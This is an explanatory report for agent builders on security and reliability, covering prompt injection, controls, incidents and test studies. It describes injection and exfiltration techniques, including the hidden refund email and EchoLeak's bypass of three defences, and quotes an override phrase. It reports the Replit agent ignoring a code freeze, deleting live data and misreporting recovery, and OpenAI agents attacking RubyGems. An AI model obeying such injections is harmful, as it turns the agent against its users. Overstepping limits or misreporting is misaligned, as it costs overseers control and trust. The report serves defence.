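# Security and reliability engineering for builders of AI agents

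## What an AI agent is, who builds it and how it can fail

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, toward a goal. A language model on its own takes in and produces text. Tools are functions that let it do other things, such as query a database, edit a file or send an email. The field has no settled definition of "agent", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an association of AI companies, but most definitions in use are close to programmer Simon Willison's, which is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) contrasts agents, in which the model picks the next step itself, with ordinary automation, which follows a fixed script.

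An agent's builders are the people who make it from a model, instructions, tools and code. They do security work to keep attackers from turning the agent against the people it serves, and reliability work to make it do its job correctly every time, even when nobody is attacking it. Both jobs fall mainly to builders because they decide what the agent can read and change, and how much it is tested before anyone relies on it.

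### The agent loop

Take an online shop with an agent that handles its support mailbox. The agent has three tools: one reads customers' emails, one looks up orders and one issues refunds. The shop's programmers built it on a model that they rent from an AI company, and the shop's support staff are its end users, the people on whose behalf it works. A customer writes in to report that a lamp from order 4417 arrived broken. The agent then goes through a loop:

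1. The harness, which is the code around the model, puts together the context: the builder's written instructions (including the refund policy), a description of each tool and the task of answering new mail.
2. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it asks for the newest email.
3. The harness runs the function and gets the email.
4. The harness adds the email to the context and sends everything to the model again.
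5. The model asks for order 4417, and the harness looks it up. The model asks for a refund of $45, and the harness pays it. When the model produces a message with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the harness sends that message to the customer.

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for builders. The model receives a tool's description and results, but not its code. Every action therefore passes through a point where ordinary software can inspect the request and refuse it. Builders can easily overlook that their own code cannot check each call to some tools, such as web search. Anthropic runs the code for these tools on its own servers and may complete several rounds of calls before the builder's application receives a response.

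The context grows as the loop runs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes this in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt with the latest results added at the end, and a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. In the shop example, the model therefore still has the customer's words in its context two steps later, when it decides the size of the refund. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one when it nears the limit.

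Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless the harness saves it. An agent's memory is usually a set of notes that the harness stores in a file or database and adds to later contexts. The support agent might keep a note that a certain customer prefers a replacement to a refund.

An agent can also use tools and data that other people maintain, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting to them. The shop might use it to reach an order system run by an outside vendor. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three components. A *server* offers tools or data. A *client* holds the connection to exactly one server. The *host*, the application containing the agent, creates the clients, keeps the full conversation and enforces security policy and consent. A server should receive only the part of the conversation it needs and should have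 no view into other servers.

The standard is very widely used. In July 2026 the project behind it counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), although that count includes automated re-installations and is a poor measure of the number of builders. Much of the protection described in the architecture depends on how each builder writes the host. For example, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, a restricted area in which commands run, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits.

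### Who controls what

Three parties shape the support agent's behaviour, and they have very different powers over it.

| Party | What it controls in the support agent |
|---|---|
| Model provider (the AI company) | The model's training, including any training to resist planted instructions; how its servers arrange the prompt; filters it runs on traffic; tools it runs on its own servers |
| Builder (the shop's programmers) | The choice of model; the instructions; the tools and their access rights; refund limits; memory; MCP servers; logs; tests before release |
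| End users (the support staff) | The settings and approval steps that the builder gives them, such as switching off a tool or approving a large refund |

A conscientious employee can reject a suspicious refund if the harness requires approval, but otherwise finds out from the accounts after the money has been paid. Anthropic built this kind of control into its own Claude applications, where users can mark each action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked. Anthropic both provides the model and builds those products, which is common among large AI companies. The shop is in the more usual position of renting a model whose training it cannot change.

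Many sources call the builder of an agent the "developer", but the Frontier Model Forum uses that word chiefly for the company responsible for the underlying model. It calls the business that serves the agent to users the "deployer", and it counts makers of tools and harnesses separately. Advice to "developers" can therefore reach people who can't act on it. For example, the shop has no use for a recommendation to train a model against attacks, though only the shop can restrict the refund tool.

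The table does not include customers, who cannot change settings or access the code. But the model reads what they write, and a dishonest customer can use that text to manipulate it.

### Two kinds of failure

A security failure is one caused by an adversary. Suppose someone buys the $45 lamp and emails a complaint. They add a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent that a manager has approved a $4,500 refund on the order. Staff who open the email see an ordinary complaint, but the agent receives all of the text, treats the hidden line as an instruction and asks the harness to refund $4,500.

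A reliability failure comes from ordinary variation, faults or error. Suppose an honest customer reports the same broken lamp. The order system stores its price in cents, as 4500, but the model reads the figure as dollars and asks the harness to refund $4,500. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* mentions this sort of error, in which an agent offers a refund it should not because of a misunderstanding or an ambiguous request, and notes that an agent can leak private data "without an attacker behind it". Other reliability failures are harder to see from the conversation. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the state it leaves behind, since an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The support agent could likewise promise a refund that never reaches the payment system.

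In both lamp stories the harness receives the same request. A few lines of code that reject any refund above $200 and pass the case to staff will stop either one, because the code checks only the amount, not how the model arrived at it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same argument with almost the same example, a retailer's customer service agent that could exceed its refund limit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells the product that the post describes, but the reasoning also applies to a check that a builder writes by hand. AWS's documentation includes such a rule, which permits refunds only below $500.

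A cap limits the loss from each refund, but an attacker can still ask for $190 or send thirty emails. A harness that retries after a timeout can also pay the same refund twice, each time under the cap. Builders can tighten the rule by checking the model's request against facts that the model cannot alter. In an AWS example about discounts, the customer's tier comes from a login credential that the model cannot change, while the order quantity comes from the model and needs checking. The shop could likewise limit each refund to the amount paid on the order, less anything already refunded, which would have held the lamp refund to $45. Rules can also take account of earlier actions. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes limits that keep a running total under a budget within one session. If every email opens a new session, though, the total would restart from zero each time, and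 the shop would need a total per customer or per day. None of these rules can verify that the lamp was really broken.

The two kinds of failure also need different measurements. An agent that mishandles one ordinary email in a thousand may be good enough for a shop that can correct occasional mistakes. But an attacker who finds wording that causes the mistake can send it repeatedly, and the error rate on ordinary emails then no longer indicates how often the agent will fail.

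### Prompt injection

The white text in the email is a prompt injection, an attack in which the model treats text slipped into its input as an instruction. This one is *indirect* because the attacker left the text in content that the agent would later read. In a *direct* injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's input. A customer could try this if the shop offered its agent through a chat window on its website.

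Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. They prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database can never run the data as a command. Prompt injection may never have a comparable cure, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

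Model providers do attach labels. Bolin explains that in the interface Codex uses, each item in the prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, and the builder's text ranks above the user's. But the labels are part of the same stream of tokens as everything else, and a model has to learn to respect them in training. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity and found that models represent text that sounds like a user's message as a user's message, even when it is labeled as a tool's output. Training can therefore make a model more resistant to prompt injection, but it doesn't create the hard boundary that a database has.

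David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The person who sent the email cannot issue refunds, so the attack uses the agent's power to do so. One rule he endorses, from an exchange between Willison and another programmer, would lower an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This is easy to apply to an agent that summarises strangers' emails, but it conflicts with the purpose of the support agent, which is to issue refunds when strangers write in. Its builder has to decide how much a deceived agent could cost the shop and set the limits accordingly.

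Two related attacks reach the agent by other routes. In *memory poisoning*, an attacker plants false information in the notes an agent keeps, so that it misbehaves in later conversations. For example, the support agent might read an email suggesting a "standing approval" for one customer's refunds, save that approval in its notes, and act on it long after the email is gone. In a *tool supply-chain compromise*, an attacker tampers with a tool or an MCP server that the agent depends on. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such a tool's code can do harm when it runs, and that its output also goes straight into the model's context.

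### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

The refund cap is a deterministic control because ordinary code outside the model enforces it and applies the same limit whatever the model outputs. Other examples are a list of permitted email recipients and a database account that can read orders but not edit them. A probabilistic control depends on a model's judgement, so it sometimes fails. Examples are a model's trained refusal to follow suspicious instructions and a classifier (a second model that sorts text into categories) that screens incoming mail for attacks. An instruction from the builder that forbids refunds above $200 is also probabilistic, however firmly worded, because the model may misread it or an attacker may persuade the model to ignore it.

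The distinction matters more for security than a high success rate might suggest. If a classifier catches 95% of malicious emails and an attacker sends twenty, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each rejection can do better.

Deterministic controls also have weaknesses. They enforce a rule as written, including its mistakes. AWS gives the example of a refund rule meant for gold and platinum customers that no request could satisfy, because it used "and" instead of "or". Code can compare two amounts, but it cannot judge whether a complaint is plausible, and a shop that limited its agent to what code can verify would lose most of its reason for using a language model. Builders therefore tend to combine the two approaches, using classifiers and training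 to make attacks rarer and code to limit the damage from those that succeed. Human approval is only partly deterministic. Code can guarantee that the harness asks a member of staff before paying, but someone who has already approved forty requests that morning may approve the next one without checking it properly.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied how well builders manage all this in several ways. Incident reports record what has gone wrong in deployed agents, and scans of live systems and web content give some idea of how often attackers try. The code of agent projects shows which safeguards and tests builders include, and interviews and surveys can show why. Studies with human participants measure what people notice and approve while an agent works for them, which indicates how much a builder can safely leave to end users.

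In attack experiments, researchers count how often a defence fails against someone trying to defeat it. In reliability experiments, they count how often an agent completes the same task over repeated runs. Researchers working on formal designs study which attacks a builder can rule out through a system's design, whatever the model does. Operators' reports describe how permissions, isolation and monitoring hold up in running systems. Expert guidance tells builders what to do, and should be judged by how much of it rests on the other kinds of evidence.

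## Incidents in deployed agents, and how often attacks are seen

Five well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show how agents fail once people rely on them. One was an agent's own mistake. Two were flaws that would have let an outsider steer an agent through text it read, but neither has any known victims. In the other two, attackers tampered with software that builders install.

### Replit's deleted database

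In July 2025, a programming agent from Replit, whose customers create applications largely by describing them, deleted the live data in a production database. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, who was running a 12-day experiment with the agent. The agent could reach the data because Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

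Lemkin complained on X that the agent had ignored his instructions, including a code freeze (a ban on further changes). Such an instruction makes unwanted changes less likely but can't rule them out. Replit was still developing a planning-only mode that would let users discuss changes with the agent without putting their live code at risk.

The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself. The application was only a demonstration, though heise online put his loss at around 100 hours of work. The Stack, a technology news site, treated the affair as mostly a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing what the agent told him about recovery. That criticism may be fair, but builders cannot count on every user to doubt the agent. If users can easily find a restore button, they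 don't have to ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he said that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". Separation does that if the agent also lacks the credentials for the production database, because then it cannot delete live data whatever the model outputs. Only Replit could make that change for all its customers.

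### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. It can read whatever the employee can read, including mail from strangers. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that a stranger could make Copilot leak internal information by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

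*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the researchers' disclosure. The attacker's email contained instructions written to look like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the instructions and placed confidential details inside a web address in its answer. The employee's application loaded that address automatically, as it would load a picture, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything or even open the email.

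Microsoft had three defences in place, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email did not resemble the attacks it was built to detect. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link. The application loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched content from other sites on request, so the attacker could route the data through it. The filter and the domain list were deterministic controls, and both had gaps that their designers had not foreseen.

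No customer is known to have lost data to EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production AI system, but the only confirmed theft was the researchers' own demonstration. Copilot's default settings left customers exposed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

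Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, notes that a dozen other products had already had similar leaks. He attributes them to what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. A builder can prevent such leaks by removing any of the three. Copilot would be of little use without private data, and many of its users want it to read incoming mail, but they have much less need for it to load remote images automatically. Without automatic image loading, an attacker who fooled the classifier would still have needed the employee to click a link.

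Reddy and Gujral also recommend marking external text in the prompt and telling the model not to follow any instructions in it. This is worth doing, but it again relies on the model to follow that instruction.

### An allowlist in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with an agent that can run commands on the programmer's computer. In Auto-Run Mode, the agent runs commands without asking each time, but programmers can restrict it to an allowlist of commands they consider safe. According to *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the agent in versions before 2.3 could run some commands that were not on the allowlist without the programmer's approval. These commands were built into the shell, the program that interprets what a user types at a command line.

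Built-in commands can change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. An attacker who reached the agent through a prompt injection could use these commands to change what an approved command does. Because the command is on the allowlist, it would still run without asking the programmer. A programmer who approved every command by hand would have had a chance to notice the change.

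The record shows no sign that anyone was harmed. A January 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708*, lists exploitation as "none" and the potential technical impact as "total". Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. A builder with a similar feature could apply the check to everything the shell will execute and start each approved command with a fresh set of variables. Running the commands in a sandbox would be safer still, because a gap in the list would not give an attacker control of the whole computer.

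EchoLeak and the Cursor flaw both arose because a builder approved something by name (a domain or a command) without accounting for what an attacker could make it do.

### A counterfeit email tool

Postmark sends email on behalf of applications. In 2025 someone uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. It looked like Postmark's own MCP server and let an agent send email through the builder's Postmark account. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm.

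The first 15 versions of the postmark-mcp package worked as advertised. The next version, released on 17 September 2025, added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* lists password reset links, invoices and customer data among the exposed content. It reports more than 1,643 total downloads but does not separate the clean versions from the malicious one. Koi, the security company that found the package, refers to "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails", but the download count cannot confirm this.

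The model made no error in this case. It called the email tool to write to a customer, and the email went to that customer. A list of permitted recipients in the harness would not have helped, because the harness checks the model's request and the package added the extra recipient after that check. The list has to be enforced downstream of the tool, for instance in the mail service.

Builders could have avoided the package by asking Postmark whether it was official. Pinning an earlier version would also have prevented the theft. A careful review at installation would have found nothing, because the early versions were clean, and it would not have covered later versions installed through automatic updates.

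### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that many applications use to send requests to language models. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The code searched the computers it ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attackers.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how the attackers got in. The two run LiteLLM, and they trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner made by others that LiteLLM used in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. Three decisions at LiteLLM then helped them:

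- The pipeline fetched whatever version of Trivy was current, instead of a fixed one.
- All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could see secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, stored where any step could read them.

The attackers used the credentials to upload their versions directly to PyPI. They never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so a builder who inspected it would have seen nothing unusual.

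The downstream victims had often also installed software without specifying a version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attack could reach anyone who installed the library that day without doing so. It could also reach people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers may install it as a component. Users of LiteLLM's official packaged image were unaffected because the image fixes the version of each component.

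LiteLLM says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and PyPI estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Over two and a half hours, the average is about 780 a minute, a little under half the usual rate. From this PyPI infers that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically.

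Much larger numbers appeared in August 2026. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security firm Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 stolen files, tied to 2,488 business domains. Another security firm, CloudSEK, reports 434,000 potentially exposed build pipelines, but it appears to have counted every file as a pipeline. A third, SOCRadar, cautions that such figures describe possible exposure, not confirmed victims. By its analysis, 95% of the affected organisations were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, because the attackers had already been collecting data for five days. That would leave roughly 125 of the 2,500 organisations whose exposure began with LiteLLM or later. The attack was serious, but most of the exposure that the headline attributes to LiteLLM came from earlier stages.

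A builder who uses LiteLLM could have avoided the malicious versions with a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of each component. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and telnyx, another package the attackers compromised, which PyPI quarantined in less than four hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises builders to pair it with a system that lets those through.

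### Test environments that reach real systems

The Replit and LiteLLM incidents both involved environments meant for development and testing. Replit's agent was working in development when it deleted production data. LiteLLM's code scanner ran in the same environment as the credentials for releasing the code. In both cases, a failure in the test environment could do as much damage as one in production, and the test environment was less well protected.

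This applies especially to agents, because testing an agent means letting it act. If the shop's programmers test their support agent with the live payment key, any refund it issues by mistake is real. A test environment that holds live credentials or can reach live systems needs to be isolated as strictly as production. It is usually simpler to give the test a dummy payment account and a copy of the order database with invented customers.

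### What case reports leave out

These cases don't show how often agents fail, because nobody publishes how many agents were running and for how long. PyPI's estimate of unpinned installations, unusually, has a denominator, but it measures how many installations were exposed to a bad update, not how many agents were harmed.

Incidents are also reported unevenly. Lemkin's lost database became news partly because he posted about it to a large audience and the agent's behaviour made a good story. A shop whose agent refunds one customer twice has no reason to tell anybody. Security flaws have a well-organised disclosure system, with CVE numbers and researchers who build reputations on their findings. There is no similar system for ordinary reliability failures, so readers of incident reports will probably overestimate the share of agent failures that involve an attacker. Several of the reports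 also come from security companies, which sell protection against the dangers they describe.

Some serious incidents become public late or through outsiders. Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx later reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, in May 2026, and described the attack as undisclosed. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that a product has had none.

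Case reports are better for learning how attacks work than how often they happen. A single case can prove that attackers can send stolen data out through an approved domain, and a builder can check for the same weakness without knowing how common it is.

### Counting injections on the public web

Researchers can estimate how common one kind of attack is by searching public web pages for planted instructions, because they know how many pages they searched. In a study published in April 2026, Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month.

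Most pages containing a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" turned out to be articles about prompt injection, so Google didn't rely on a phrase search alone. After searching for well-known phrases, it used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed the results.

Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners planted jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others asked AI systems to add context to their summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some sites tried to drive AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The two kinds Google classed as malicious were a small number of attempts to steal data and some attempts to make an assistant delete the user's files. Google judged these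 attempts crude and found no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

The study's best-known result is that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for that. Google interprets the rise as a sign of growing interest among attackers, which is plausible, but a change over three months is weak evidence of a trend.

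In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the absolute numbers that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches by automatic grouping and manual review and kept fewer than half, leaving 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

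The study also sorted the injections by who had put them there:

| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Outside contributors, such as employers posting job adverts | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and forum posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Four-fifths of the injections came from the sites' own operators. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page and visitors do not normally see. One operator can add a header to thousands of pages at once, so the number of hosts is a better guide to how many operators do this than the number of pages. Across a wider collection that also drew on two other search services, the largest groups of injections tried to protect a site's content or detect AI visitors, and a smaller group tried to manipulate reputations. Many of these people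 are defending their sites against automated readers rather than trying to rob anyone, but an agent that obeys their instructions still fails at its user's task.

User comments make up under 2% of the total, but they matter to builders because they appear on 81 hosts whose operators may be trustworthy. An agent restricted to reputable sites can still read whatever strangers have posted there.

Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The security company Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains, and its researchers said this suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But the repetition could also come from people copying jokes and bot deterrents from one another. The most common template asks the AI system to return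 random numbers, which is an unlikely aim for organised crime. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Both web studies began with a search for known phrases, so they undercount attacks that use other wording. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like a normal business request, and a phrase search would probably have missed it too. Google's finding that attackers are unsophisticated may partly reflect this method, which finds crude attacks most easily. The archive also leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and private email, which was the route into both Copilot and the shop's support agent. An attacker who wants refunds from one shop will write to that shop rather than plant text on a public page.

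### Attempts and successes

These scans counted only planted text, not the agents that read it, obeyed it or caused harm as a result. Google expects that most of the destructive instructions it found would fail.

Khodayari and colleagues went further and tested how often models comply with injections. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models received the page in a form that preserved its structure, such as which text was a heading and which was a comment, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The builder chooses that form when writing the tool that fetches pages, so preserving the structure is an easy precaution, although it still relies on the model to ignore the injection.

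Multiplying these rates by the eight pages in a million does not give an agent's risk, because agents do not visit pages at random and the injections in the trials were mostly crude ones that nobody had tuned against a particular product. Stealing data also takes more than getting a model to obey an instruction while it summarises a page. In EchoLeak, the data still had to leave the company, and it could do so because the application loaded the image.

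## What the code of agent projects shows about safeguards and tests

Many builders publish their agents' code, so researchers can count the safeguards and tests in it whether or not the agent has ever failed. These counts can show how common a precaution is among these projects, which incident reports cannot.

### Tests and safeguards in 157 projects

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agents as they stood in May 2026. Each had at least 100 GitHub stars and let a model take actions such as running commands, editing files or controlling a browser. Nearly half were programming agents, and the rest included personal assistants, research agents and browser agents.

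The researchers recorded four layers of each project:

- *Execution surfaces* are the routes by which people can start the agent or the agent can act, such as a chat window, a command line or a plugin.
- *Safeguards* are the limits on those actions, such as approval steps and sandboxes.
- *Testing artifacts* are the tests and evaluations in the code.
- *Risk scenarios* are situations in which the agent might reach something sensitive, such as a password or a payment.

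Most projects had tests, but very few had tests against prompt injection. A project can appear in more than one row of this table:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests of ordinary code | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and tests in which someone plays the attacker | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection and similar adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

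A conventional test might check that a refund tool reads an amount correctly. A security test checks that the agent cannot cross a boundary. For example, the browser agent Browser Use has tests that try to open a forbidden domain and confirm that the harness blocks the attempt. An evaluation gives the model a task and checks which tools it chooses.

The 5.1% figure probably understates how many projects have some protection against injection. For example, an ordinary test that the harness refuses a $4,500 refund also covers the case where an injection caused the request. But such a test can't show whether hostile text would make the agent misuse an action it is allowed to take, such as sending one customer's details to another. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which outside text could influence a later sensitive action. They report that 97.8% of these projects, apparently 44 of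 the 45, had no adversarial test.

Safeguards were more common than tests of this kind. Among the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 92.6% had some form of approval or authorisation and 69.6% had some sandboxing or isolation. Builders thus rely most on approval, which often depends on a person paying attention. Safeguards for credentials were less common. Of the 155 projects where a password or key could leak through the configuration, 36.1% had no visible code for managing secrets or removing them from logs and outputs.

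### Two routes to the same refund

The study's main finding is that this protection is uneven. A project may guard one route to a capability but leave another route to it open.

Suppose the shop gives its staff a chat window for directing the support agent. When the agent asks to pay a refund, the window shows the amount and an "Approve" button. Later the programmers add an administrative interface that lets a manager tell the agent to clear a backlog of emails overnight. Nobody is there to approve refunds at night, so the new code passes the agent's requests straight to the refund tool. The approval step still works, but only in the chat window. If the email with the white text arrives during the day, an employee sees a $4,500 refund for a lamp and rejects it, but if the email is in the overnight backlog, the agent pays the refund without anyone reviewing it.

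Someone checking whether this project requires approval for refunds would find the approval code and might stop there. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the action or asset it protects rather than to an interface. In the shop, the refund tool itself would refuse any request without a recorded approval, and overnight requests would wait until morning. They also recommend a test that fails if anyone removes the control. The programmers could request an unapproved $4,500 refund through each route and check that the payment system receives nothing. This test doesn't need a model, so it is cheap to run and gives the same result every time.

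Dai and colleagues use the term *risk chain* for a series of steps that are ordinary on their own but together lead to a sensitive action. The overnight refund is an example of what they call a "mode-switch-to-privilege" chain. A customer's email arrives, a manager starts the overnight run, the agent reads the email and the refund tool pays. Each step would pass a test on its own, but together they are dangerous because the agent is running in a mode that lacks the usual check. They found the elements of this chain in 123 projects (78.3%).

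The researchers describe the chains as situations that need review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities, so some of the 123 projects may have no open route. Similarly, they found that 152 of the 157 projects offer several routes to similar powers, but they did not count how many leave one unguarded. One example of an unguarded route is in hexstrike-ai, where they found a route that required no login and could reach the host computer's command line, and they found no sandbox around it.

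### How thoroughly tests exercise the harness

A project counts as having tests even if it has only one trivial test. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thorough the tests were in ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, and OpenHands, a programming agent. Each had at least 10,000 stars and tests that the researchers could run.

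They paid particular attention to the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output, such as code that reads a refund request and decides whether to pay it. These parts made up 22% of the lines on average but 32% of the branches, which are the points where a program takes one path or another. The researchers used three measures, which can be illustrated with a rule that sends refunds above $200 to staff:

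- *Line coverage* is the share of lines that the tests run. A test with a $45 refund runs the line that compares the amount with $200.
- *Branch coverage* is the share of possible outcomes that the tests try. The $45 test tries only one of the two, because it never triggers the referral to staff.
- The *mutation score* measures whether tests notice mistakes. The researchers insert small faults, such as changing "above" to "below", and count how many make at least one test fail.

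In the code that depends on the model, the tests ran 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches, and caught 34% of the inserted faults. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran without checking the results closely enough to detect them. For example, a test can run the whole refund process without checking the amount refunded.

The rest of the code was not tested much better. Across whole projects, line coverage was slightly higher, at 49%, and branch coverage was slightly lower, at 37%. The results therefore show more clearly that the projects were thinly tested overall than that developers especially neglected the code around the model.

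Results also varied widely between projects. The tests of RD-Agent, a research agent, ran 5% of its model-dependent lines and caught 4% of the faults. For Kimi Code, a programming agent, the figures were 93% and 71%. Kimi Code's programmers had built reusable stand-ins for the model, which return scripted responses in the right format. With such a stand-in, the shop could test how its harness handles a request for $45, one for $4,500 and one with no amount, without waiting for a real model to produce them.

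In a sample of 700 branch points, tests tried every outcome at 26% and no outcome at 50%. Rules that permit or forbid an action, such as a cap on refunds, were fully tested most often, at about half, though the sample included only 30 of them. Code for recovering from errors was fully tested in 18% of cases, and code for coordinating the agent's work in 14%. Gaps in error-recovery tests can hide serious bugs, such as a retry after a timeout that pays a customer twice.

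### Using a model to write the missing tests

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for the untested code. Without enough information about a harness, the model may invent inputs the harness would never receive, such as a tool call with a required field missing. HarnessTester instructs the model to follow the formats required between parts of the harness and lets it look up their definitions.

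Given two hours per project, the tool raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points, a gain 76% larger than that of the best existing test generator for each project. The benefits were uneven. On OpenClaw, by far the largest of the ten projects, the mutation score rose by only 0.39 points.

Higher coverage is useful only if the tests also find bugs. The researchers tried HarnessTester on 250 past bugs that the projects' own tests had missed, and it found 43. The best existing generators found two. HarnessTester still missed about five out of six bugs, even though the researchers gave each tool the name of the function or class that contained the bug. A builder would not have that information.

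The tool did better on recent versions of the agents, where it found 122 real bugs. Of these, 88 were new to the developers, who had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. Generating the tests cost about $82, although the researchers also had to inspect every failure by hand. This looks like a cheap way for builders to find more bugs, but finding none would be weak evidence that few remain. The tool also tests only the code around the model. It can show that the harness correctly handles a model's request for a $45 refund, but not that the refund was justified.

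### Tools get most of the tests, and prompts almost none

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 439 agent applications and 39 frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. It sorts their tests by the part of the agent each one checks. Over 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflows, which behave predictably. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans what to do, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests.

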